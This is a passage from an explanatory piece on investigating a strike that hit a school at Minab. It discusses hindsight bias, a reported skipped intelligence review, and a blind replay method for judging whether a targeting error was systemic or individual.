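Investigators could easily make the same mistake about Minab. The fence, the analyst's note and the warnings all point clearly to a school now, but before the strike they were scattered among the records of more than a thousand other targets. An investigator should therefore ask how many other records had similar warnings and what a careful officer could have found in the time available, though the number of records doesn't excuse anyone who saw a warning and ignored it.

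Secrecy also limits what a force can learn. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace it. CNN's sources said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped commanders still carrying out strikes avoid mistakes.

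Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by replaying a case with people who don't know how it ended. They would mix the original record with 50 others and give the set to several teams from similar units, with the same screens, warnings and deadline. If eight out of ten teams approve the target, retraining the original team won't do much, and the force has to change the records, the display or the deadline. If only one team approves it, investigators should look more closely at the original team's training or judgement. For Minab, the testers would have to disguise the town and the building, because officers who recognised them would know what they were supposed to find.
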